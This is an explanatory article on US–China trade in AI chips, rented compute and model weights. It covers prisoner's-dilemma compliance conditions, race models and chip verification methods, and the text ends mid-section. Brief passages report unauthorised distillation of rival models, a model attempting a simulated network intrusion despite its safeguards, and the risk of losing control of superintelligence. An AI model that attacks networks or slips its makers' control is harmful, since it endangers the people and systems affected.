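# Trade in AI Chips, Compute and Model Weights between Rival States

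## What can rival states transfer to each other in AI?

Trade in AI between rival states is the sale, rental or gift of what is needed to build and use advanced AI, namely specialised chips, computing time on machines that stay abroad, and finished models. In practice the rivals are the United States and China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces the most capable models to a small number of firms in those two countries, whose governments have both shown they are willing to decide who else may use them. No higher authority can enforce a bargain between the two, so how long a bargain lasts depends on what each side stands to gain by breaking it, and that depends on what has been transferred. Chips in Shenzhen and remote access to a data centre in Malaysia can support much the same calculations, but the remote access is easier to cut off if the two governments fall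 out.

### Training and running a model

These models are networks of simple processing units joined by adjustable connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the largest models have trillions of weights. In training, a developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Later stages fit the model to particular uses and need less computing power but a lot of human labour. The finished weights are stored in a very large but easily copied computer file, which contains most of what the developer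 paid for.

Inference means running a finished model. A single answer takes little computing power, but a popular service gives many answers, and newer "reasoning" models use more power for each one because they work through many intermediate steps before replying. A shortage of chips therefore limits a country's ability both to build models and to use them. "Compute" means the computing power for both.

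An AI chip is a processor built for the core work of a neural network, which is multiplying large tables of numbers. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first used to draw images in games and can do many of these multiplications at once. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured the products of Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, from the mid-2000s to 2025. They found that speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, today's best chip will be less than a quarter as fast as the best chip three years from now. It will still work, but an owner who cannot buy newer chips will fall steadily behind.

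US export rules grade chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design that analysts often use as a yardstick, does about a thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that regulators also add up the TPP of groups of chips. A US rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, equal to about 750 H100s, which is a small fraction of what a leading developer uses to train a model.

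### What the recipient keeps

A buyer of chips can move them, resell them or switch them from civilian to military work, and the seller cannot take them back. The seller can still withhold new generations of chips, spare parts, software updates and engineers who can repair a faulty cluster. This may give the seller real leverage, but it is hard to measure how much. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from April 2026, notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, but leaves open how well other engineers could keep them running. Physically having the chips also matters for some uses. Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026).

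Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, usually for rent. Tan considers it more than enough for training frontier models, analysing intelligence and most commercial work. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, has used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, which is enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. The provider can end access by closing the customer's account, which leaves the customer with no hardware. But a customer that has trained a model on rented chips can keep it by copying the weights home before the lease ends.

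Weights are the most complete of these transfers and the hardest to reverse. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer's knowledge, retrain it for new tasks and remove its safeguards. A developer might give weights to one foreign partner under contract, or release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes open release as irreversible. A hosting site can delete its own copy, which may stop casual users, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. The developer also cannot force users to install a fix. The recipient still needs chips to run the model, so weights and compute are partly complements, and a transfer of one is worth less without the other.

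API access gives the recipient the least. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. The customer sends questions to the provider's servers and receives answers, but the weights stay on those servers. The provider can watch the traffic, refuse requests and cut the customer off. A government can also quickly cause such a cutoff. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before it provided its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

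A model's answers can still transfer some of its abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely do this with their own models, but a rival can also do it without permission by buying or disguising API access and collecting the replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art ones. The student must already be a competent model, and distillation alone cannot push beyond the frontier because it needs an existing teacher. In April 2026 the US House Select Committee on China accused China of extracting the abilities of American models through "industrial-scale fraud" (Pearson, 2026, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*). If the accusation is right, cutting off an API customer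 ends the service but does not remove abilities already copied.

### Who supplies what

American firms, above all Nvidia and its smaller competitor AMD, design the leading AI chips but do not make them. Nvidia's recent designs rely on manufacturing processes at TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, so the American position depends on factories near the Chinese coast. The US government nevertheless uses the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over many chips made abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the rule among the controls still in force.

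The resulting distribution of compute is lopsided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research institute that tracks the industry, puts 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, arrived at a somewhat larger Chinese share, about an eighth of the world total, because it also counted chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It expressed the total as 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 4.8 million:

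| Source of China's compute | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chips from Chinese firms | 904,000 |
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

Without the rented chips, China's share in this count falls to about 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure. ChinaTalk took much of its sales data from Epoch AI, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two counts were independent. The rental and smuggling figures are the least certain, and both come from simulations with many assumed inputs. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites a later estimate, from the Institute for Progress in Washington, that remote access provides 24% of China's compute, while ChinaTalk's numbers imply 36%. By either estimate, a large part of the compute China uses is in other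 countries.

China's own chip industry is growing from a low base. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the industry's leader, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, Huawei's share could be around 1% by 2028.

Chinese firms are much stronger in models. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi are among the most capable open-weight models, and developers in many countries, including the United States, build on them. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that company researchers in both countries cite models from both, but American patents rarely mention Chinese ones. They suspect that lawyers and procurement rules keep the names out of patents, and that commercial use is higher than the patents suggest.

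China's other strength lies further down the supply chain. It makes 93% of the world's magnets containing rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, sensors and weapons. Tan describes these magnets as a crucial input for the American defence sector. China also restricts exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in products from chips to military equipment. Each country can thus hurt the other by withholding goods, but a shortage of magnets interrupts production within months, while a shortage of chips slows a whole line of research for years.

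### Cooperation, and why rivals might want it

Much of what crosses the border is not cooperation between the two states. International relations scholars commonly say that states cooperate when each adjusts its policy on condition that the other does the same. A shared interest doesn't meet that definition by itself. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has defended new export controls on AI partly by citing the danger that non-state actors will use advanced models to attack critical infrastructure. American officials have the same worry, and each government can act on it at home whatever the other does. One-sided transfers don't meet the definition either. Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen models for commercial reasons, and an American company can download them even if Washington concedes nothing.

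The 2025 dispute over rare earths fits the definition better. The United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by Chinese companies, and China responded to this and to American tariffs with sweeping restrictions on rare-earth exports. In a one-year truce, the United States then suspended the extension in exchange for China suspending its restrictions, and either side could resume its measures if the other did. In November 2026, after new American chip rules, China still extended a related pause on mineral controls while it waited to see how strictly the United States would enforce the rules, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

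The most obvious reason for a state to help a rival is money. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and much of that money ends up with American suppliers. But the revenue goes to companies, while any harm to national security falls on the whole country, so a profitable sale is not necessarily good for the state that permits it.

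A second reason is influence. Nvidia argues that foreign developers who build on American chips come to depend on American technology. Supporters of controls reply that access gives Chinese companies the time they need to catch up, after which they will no longer depend on it. Jin and colleagues found that, around major American policy announcements, copying and modification of open AI software rose more in projects associated with China (0.143 extra copies per project per week) than in projects associated with the United States (0.012). This fits the idea that restrictions push Chinese developers towards technology that Washington does not control, but it is weak evidence because it rests on timing and does not isolate the cause. Dependence also lets the supplier threaten to cut off access, but that threat can lose its force. Tan observes that the United States can cut off rented compute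 only once, and that Beijing already presses Chinese companies to use domestic chips.

Rivals may also trade to get something they cannot soon make for themselves. China wants compute, and the United States wants magnets and minerals. The US government may also get information, since American law allows it to collect intelligence on foreigners from American cloud providers. How much it learns this way is not public.

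Safety is the least developed motive. Each side has some interest in knowing how dangerous the other's models are, and access lets it find out and at least prepare. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested the cyber abilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model completed a simulated intrusion into a corporate network once in ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

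### The main dates

The United States first imposed sweeping restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. It tightened them a year later to cover products that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the limits (Reuters, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*). In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump opened the way for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export licences for the weights of its most capable models and, with immediate effect, required exporters to register such transfers (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules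 and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

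## When does an agreement between rivals hold without an enforcer?

No court could enforce the 2025 truce over rare earths, so it relied on each side's power to resume its restrictions. Political scientists usually analyse such arrangements with the prisoner's dilemma, a game devised in 1950 by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the game, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet if both cheat they end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

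Suppose that one state allows sales of AI chips for civilian use only, and the other promises a steady supply of magnets in return. The buyer of the chips could cheat by moving some of them to a weapons laboratory. The seller could cheat by holding back promised chips while the magnets kept arriving. In each period, say a quarter of a year, a state receives one of four payoffs:

- T if it cheats while the other complies
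- C if both comply
- P if both stop cooperating
- S if it complies while the other cheats

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > C > P > S. In a single round, a state does better by cheating whether its partner complies (T > C) or cheats (P > S). Two rational states therefore both cheat and get P, although each would get more, C, if both complied.

Repeated dealings can make an agreement hold without an enforcer, because a state that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Repetition does not help if both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both cheat there, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. But if there is no known last round, states that are patient enough can cooperate in every round, a standard result that Abraham, Kavner and Moon recount in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma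 in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). How patient they must be depends on how long cheating stays hidden and on what the cheater keeps afterwards.

### The compliance condition

Let d be the weight a state gives to a payoff one period away, compared with the same payoff now. If d is 0.9 per quarter, the state values a benefit three months away at 90% of the same benefit now, and one a year away at about 66%. A state may have a low d because it is impatient, or because the bargain might collapse for unrelated reasons, such as a change of government.

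Let k be the detection lag, the number of periods a state can cheat before the other finds out and stops cooperating. Let A be the lasting gain, which the cheater still receives in each period after cooperation ends. A might come from chips that stay in the cheater's country or from a model the cheater has already copied.

A state that always complies receives C in every period. The total value of that stream, with later payoffs discounted, is C/(1 − d). A state that cheats receives T for k periods and then P + A for good, which is worth

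[T(1 − d^k) + d^k(P + A)]/(1 − d).

Complying is at least as good as cheating when C ≥ T(1 − d^k) + d^k(P + A). Rearranged, for T greater than P + A, this becomes

**d^k ≥ (T − C)/(T − P − A).**

The numerator is what the cheater gains in each period before discovery, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls afterwards. The left side is the weight a state gives to payoffs after discovery, which is small if cheating takes a long time to discover or the government is impatient. The condition must hold for each state separately.

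Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived the same condition in continuous time for the case in which A is zero. His lag includes both the time a state needs to notice a violation and the time it needs to respond. A government that learns of a violation after a month and then argues for a year about what to do has a lag of thirteen months.

Now suppose that A is large enough for P + A to equal C. The fraction is then exactly 1, and d^k is below 1 for any lag, as long as the state values the future less than the present. The bargain therefore fails however patient the state is, because a cheater gets T for a while and afterwards does no worse than if it had stayed honest. If P + A is greater than C, the cheater does better after discovery than an honest state would.

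The usual textbook values are T = 5, C = 3 and P = 1. Nobody has measured these payoffs for trade in AI, and only the ratios between their differences matter. With d = 0.9 per quarter and no lasting gain, the fraction is 2/4, and the longest tolerable lag is about 6.6 quarters, or 20 months. With A = 1 the fraction rises to 2/3 and the lag falls to 3.8 quarters, a little under a year. With A = 2 no lag is short enough. More patience lengthens the tolerable lag in the upper rows of this table but does nothing for the last one:

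| Lasting gain A | Longest lag in quarters, d = 0.8 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 2 | none | none | none |

At d = 0.9, compliance is worth 30 in total. With a detection lag of exactly one year, cheating for four quarters is worth 23.8 if the cheater keeps nothing afterwards. It is worth 30.3, slightly more than compliance, if the cheater keeps a gain of 1 per quarter. The same inspection speed can therefore be enough to deter cheating on one kind of transfer but too slow for another.

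### What verification, capture of gains and retaliation change

Verification shortens k. It may also lower T, since a state that has to hide a diverted cluster can probably use it less freely. But if P + A has reached C, verification alone cannot sustain the bargain unless inspectors catch the cheating before the cheater gains anything from it.

The term A, capture of gains, depends mostly on what crosses the border, and is smaller for rented compute than for copied weights. A also tends to grow with the detection lag, because a longer deception lets the cheater accumulate more, so slow detection weakens the agreement both directly and by raising A. If A starts at zero and grows by 0.25 with every undetected quarter, the tolerable lag in the example falls from 6.6 quarters to about 3.9.

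Some gains fade, such as the value of a diverted chip as newer ones overtake it. Suppose the chip's value to the cheater halves every 1.43 years, the doubling time Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for chip speed. At d = 0.9, a gain that starts at 2 when the other side finds out and then fades at this rate is worth about as much as a steady gain of 1. The tolerable lag is then 3.9 quarters instead of none. This probably overstates the fading, because an old chip still does many jobs well.

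Stopping trade leaves the cheater with the ordinary P, but the victim can lower it by also imposing tariffs or withholding some other good. P and A enter the condition only as a sum, so a penalty of 1 per quarter cancels a lasting gain of 1. With A = 2, a penalty of 2 takes P from 1 to −1 and restores the full 6.6 quarters. The penalty must last as long as the gain, and it usually hurts the punisher too, which may make the threat hard to believe.

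P can also rise without anybody cheating. As China's own chip industry grows, China loses less when American supplies stop. Raising P by 0.5 shortens the tolerable lag as much as raising A by 0.5. A seller can lengthen the tolerable lag by making the bargain more valuable to keep. With A = 1, raising C from 3 to 3.5 brings it back to 6.6 quarters. But a more generous supply of chips may raise T and A along with C.

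### What the model leaves out

In the model, the other side always discovers cheating after k periods and never accuses an honest state, but real monitoring produces false alarms. If a single accusation ended cooperation for good, as in the "grim trigger" strategy behind the condition, a mistaken report about one missing shipment could destroy a bargain both sides wanted to keep. Milder punishments make cooperation more likely to survive mistakes but deter cheating less. Inspection also has no drawbacks in the model, whereas real inspectors may see things the inspected state has good reason to hide.

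The model treats each state as one decision-maker, but smugglers break export rules for profit, sometimes without any government's approval. A government cannot deter them by complying itself, and its rival may punish it for a violation it did not know about.

Assuming equal payoffs is another simplification, and it affects the result. Fearon showed that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more to gain by cheating. Suppose the two states in the textbook example split the six units of benefit 4 and 2 instead of 3 and 3. With no lasting gain, the favoured state would tolerate a lag of about 13 quarters, but the other would tolerate only 2.7. The deal needs both states, so the limit is 2.7 quarters. A seller that insists on terms too far in its own favour may therefore get a deal that does not last.

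The victim's payoff, S, does not appear in the condition. That makes sense if both states are certain that the condition holds, since neither then expects to be a victim. A government that is only fairly confident will care a lot about S, and may refuse a deal that appears to meet the condition because being wrong would be disastrous.

Another assumption is that the payoffs stay the same from one period to the next, whatever the two states trade. This is the hardest assumption to accept when the states are rivals, because the goods they trade may change which of them is stronger.

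### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

International relations scholars have debated this question since the 1980s as the problem of relative gains. Liberal institutionalists held that states care mainly about their own absolute gains, so repeated dealings and international institutions can sustain cooperation. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that they had misunderstood how the absence of a higher authority discourages states from cooperating. On this realist view, a state may turn down a profitable exchange because its partner would profit more and might one day use that advantage against it.

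The effect on the compliance condition can be large. Suppose each state subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, and S is 0. The value of mutual compliance then falls from 3 to 1.5 and the value of mutual stoppage from 1 to 0.5, while T stays at 5 because the rival's payoff in that case is 0. With no lasting gain, the tolerable lag falls from 6.6 quarters to 2.4. If each state subtracts all of its rival's payoff, mutual compliance is worth zero to both and no agreement holds.

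That exercise treats concern about relative gains as part of what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, derived the concern from the constraints states face. States in Powell's model want only absolute gains. If war is too damaging to be a realistic option, a partner's extra gain does no harm and cooperation is feasible. If force is a realistic option, the state that gained more can later use its advantage to take something from the other, and cooperation breaks down. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), the political scientist Steven Miller compares this reasoning to how economists study firms. They assume that firms pursue profit under both competition and monopoly, and explain their different behaviour by the market they are in. In the same way, a state's security situation should explain how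 much it worries about relative gains.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it ignored other important reasons why states care about relative gains. The objection has some force for AI, because an advantage can be useful without war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so open war between them would be ruinous, and Powell's argument taken narrowly would leave them fairly free to trade. But a state with better AI might break into its rival's networks more easily, and the rare-earth dispute showed that a government can use control of supply to extract concessions.

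Fearon sets a demanding test for a relative-gains problem. One state must fear that its partner will use the strength it gains for threats or extortion, and the partner must be unable to promise credibly that it won't. The two must also be unable to divide the benefits in a way that preserves their relative power. Fearon found little evidence of such a problem in the best-known case studies, which concerned trade disputes between the United States, Europe and Japan. The governments bargained hard over who would gain more but showed few signs of fearing military threats or extortion. Those states were allies, however, so the finding is weak evidence about the United States and China.

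Dividing the benefits is also difficult when one side receives chips and the other receives money. President Trump attached a 25% fee to the H200 sales to China, which gives the American government some of the profit (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*). The fee would keep the two countries' relative power unchanged only if the United States could turn the money into power about as well as China can turn the chips into power, and nobody has shown that it can.

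The compliance condition depends on the threat of retaliation. Fearon points out that this threat may fail if an exchange today changes bargaining power tomorrow, because the victim may no longer be strong enough to punish. In the model, the cheater's P after discovery is then higher than it was when the two states signed. A bargain can meet the condition today and fail it in three years because of what the states have traded in the meantime. Miller mentions the extreme case, in which one side can eliminate the other. There is then no later round, so the repeated prisoner's dilemma no longer describes the situation.

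### Agreeing on terms

States have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it. Fearon argues that a long view of the future makes a deal easier to enforce but harder to reach. Better terms become more valuable because the side that wins them will benefit for longer, which gives each side a reason to hold out.

Fearon models the bargaining stage as a war of attrition. Two deals are possible, each state prefers a different one, and both go without the benefits of a deal until one concedes. In one of Fearon's examples, each state gains 20% more from its preferred deal than from the other, compared with having no agreement, and both governments discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the average delay is one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is 63%. If the governments were more patient and discounted the future by only 5% a year, Fearon's formula would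 give an average delay of two years and a 39% chance of agreement within the first year.

The early Cold War arms race may be an example. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, favoured holding out for better terms despite the expense, because he expected that the Soviet Union would have to give way first. Fearon notes that patience risks a long stalemate but does not make one certain, since real negotiators can split the difference in many ways and some bargaining models with continuous offers predict immediate agreement.

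Governments that expect any deal to collapse have no reason to negotiate seriously, so they may sign something vague or not negotiate at all. The serious agreements that researchers can study are therefore mostly ones that looked enforceable from the start. Their good record of compliance is weak evidence of whether states would have kept the agreements they never attempted. If nobody has proposed a particular chip deal, it may be because the deal could not be enforced or because each side is waiting for the other to concede.

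### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Some writers on AI think the right game is the stag hunt, not the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. International relations scholars also call this a trust dilemma. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that C is greater than T. A state that expects its partner to comply wants to comply too, and cheats only because it fears that the partner will. T − C is then negative in the compliance condition, so cheating is unattractive however long detection takes, provided that P + A also stays below C.

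Babic and Wong apply the stag hunt to the H200 decision. They argue that AI models are not rivalrous, meaning that one country's use doesn't prevent another's, and that both countries would gain from commercial development and from avoiding dangerous misunderstandings. These gains are plausible, but the argument doesn't show that the decision is a stag hunt. That depends on how each country ranks the possible outcomes, and two countries can run the same model while each fears what the other will do with it. Chips are rivalrous in any case, because a chip in one data centre is not available to another.

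Abraham and colleagues, at RAND, show more exactly where the boundary lies. They model a race between two states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each state chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The winner's payoff is W and the other state's is L. If both states move at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower state's chance falls below 50%, to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm H, which might come from an uncontrolled system or from misuse.

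Starting from mutual restraint, a state that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x. It therefore gains (0.5 − x)(W − L) and loses H. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a stag hunt (the RAND researchers say "coordination game") if it is smaller. Take W = 100, L = 20 and x = 0.3, numbers chosen only for illustration. The gain from accelerating alone is 16, and everything depends on whether H is above or below that:

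| What a state does | Payoff if H = 10 | Payoff if H = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the baseline, as does its rival | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| Keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Accelerates, as does its rival | 50 | 35 |

If the harm is smaller, each state does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. If the harm is larger, restraint is the best reply to restraint, but accelerating is still the best reply to accelerating, because the rival has already brought the harm on both states. So even when a technology is very dangerous, rival states will not cooperate unless each can be reasonably sure that the other will show restraint.

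In a repeated version, the two states choose again in every round until AGI arrives and the game ends. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because the returns on ordinary AI in the meantime count for more. Suppose both states fix their pace until AGI arrives and H is 10. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, restraint holds when its interim return exceeds the return from accelerating alone by at least 0.67 per round. At a 50% chance, the required difference is 6. This is hard to meet because the state that moves faster would usually earn more in the meantime as well. The threat of permanent retaliation loosens the requirement. If AGI is unlikely enough in each round, restraint holds as long as both states earn more under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration. The threat weakens as AGI seems closer, for the same reason that a known last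 round undermines cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a firmer conclusion about artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that anyone who accepts two assumptions made by advocates of an American race to superintelligence should not want to race. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage decisive enough to defeat even nuclear deterrence. The other is that states act rationally, understand this, and put their own survival first. Their first reason is that a rival that saw decisive defeat coming might attack the project before it was finished. Second, a system able to overpower the world's armies would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the sudden leap in ability that a decisive advantage requires would leave them little time to learn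 how to control it. Third, even a controlled system would give its operators enough power to overturn their own country's democracy.

If racing is that dangerous, each state prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table matches their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too. This is why they think a treaty against superintelligence could work with quite imperfect verification.

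The 11% depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would not race. At 9.9, it would need to be 91% confident. Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational state might race. In their example, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, and the chance that China will build one if America does not at 20%. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it races. Reassurance about China's plans would change that decision if it brought the 20% below 10%.

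The RAND model and *The Manhattan Trap* differ mainly over whether the prize and the danger grow together. Abraham and colleagues treat H as independent of W and L, and list this among the limits of their model. Katzke and Futerman base their argument on a connection between the two, since the power that makes superintelligence worth having also makes it dangerous. If they are right, and H is a fixed fraction h of the gap between winning and losing, the size of the prize cancels out of the RAND inequality. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma only if h is smaller than 0.5 − x. With x = 0.3, a shared harm greater than a fifth of the gap makes the race a stag hunt. If a small head start nearly decides the race, x is close to zero and the harm has to exceed about half of the gap.

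How each government perceives the dangers matters as much as the true numbers, and both analyses assume that the two governments perceive them in the same way. If Washington thinks H is 25 and Beijing thinks it is 10, then in the RAND example Beijing has a reason to accelerate whatever Washington does. If Washington knows this, it should accelerate too. Evidence about the risks could therefore do more for restraint than a promise from either government, provided both believe it.

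Neither model includes trade, and most ways of breaking a chip bargain would not risk a catastrophe for both states. A state that moves civilian chips to intelligence analysis or weapons design gains something at little risk to itself, so T is greater than C and the prisoner's dilemma applies. Katzke and Futerman partly agree. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because AI's military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and both will be widespread, and they limit their optimism to superintelligence projects. If both governments feared the result of such a project, a promise not to use imported chips for it might hold with fairly weak checks. A promise to keep the same chips out of ordinary military work has to meet the compliance condition, which requires the lag to be short enough and the lasting gain small enough that cheating is not worthwhile.

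## What can be checked after a transfer, and what does checking reveal?

How long cheating stays hidden depends on what the recipient promised. A supplier of AI chips or computing time may want to know where the chips are, who uses them, what they compute, and what happened to any model they produced. To enforce a ban on re-export, the supplier only has to know where the chips are. To enforce a promise to keep them out of weapons research, it has to know who uses them and what they compute. If the recipient promised not to copy a model, anyone with access to the file can duplicate it without leaving a visible trace.

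Engineers have proposed many ways to answer these questions, but the most useful ones are the least ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the engineering literature and rated 20 methods on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term, in need of research, and speculative. The ratings for those that matter most here are:

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
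|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Location and number of chips | Deployable now |
| Registry that follows each chip from the factory | Location and owner | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay | Location | Near-term, but tamper-resistant versions need research |
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | User and amount of compute | Deployable now |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | User | Near-term |
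| Power monitoring | Presence of a large cluster | Deployable now for coarse detection |
| Automatic classification of workloads | Type of computation | Deployable now if the operator cooperates |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Which program ran | Needs research |
| Operation counters built into the chip | Amount of computation | Needs research |
| Proof of training, with partial re-running | How a model was trained | Needs research |

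Ansari relied on published accounts, not new tests, and took the more cautious view when the accounts disagreed. The methods that are ready mostly count and locate chips, while methods that could show what a chip has done still need years of work.

### Where are the chips?

Chips are easiest to locate if they are tracked from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider it feasible to follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre, because so few companies make the essential components and equipment. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could then visit the buyer's data centres, count the chips and leave cameras to detect any removals. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms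 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin such inspections immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. However, tracking would not cover chips sold before it began, and inspections need a lot of staff.

A location check can replace some of the visits. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. Using several servers can narrow its position down to a country or region. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Ansari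 cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. According to Scher and Thiergart, the main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key from the chip could fake the chip's location.

Neither method finds chips that nobody declared. To find those, a government has to look for the buildings that house them, and larger buildings are much easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts of power. Such a data centre needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building with a footprint of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less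 useful for finding smaller data centres. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, as do many ordinary businesses.

The 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source test, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten say this does not establish the smallest facility anyone could find, because intelligence agencies may have better methods and combining methods works better than using one. The figure also applies only if nobody is hiding the facility. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their analysis covers technical feasibility but not legal barriers, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement,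 or what happens after a discovery.

The American rule of November 2026 applies from about 750 H100s, less than a tenth of the number that satellites can reliably find, so a government enforcing it has to depend on company records, informants and spies. Records cover more than satellites do but also have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only 15%.

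### What smuggling shows about existing checks

American export controls already depend on information about where chips are, and the amount of smuggling is a rough indication of how good that information has been.

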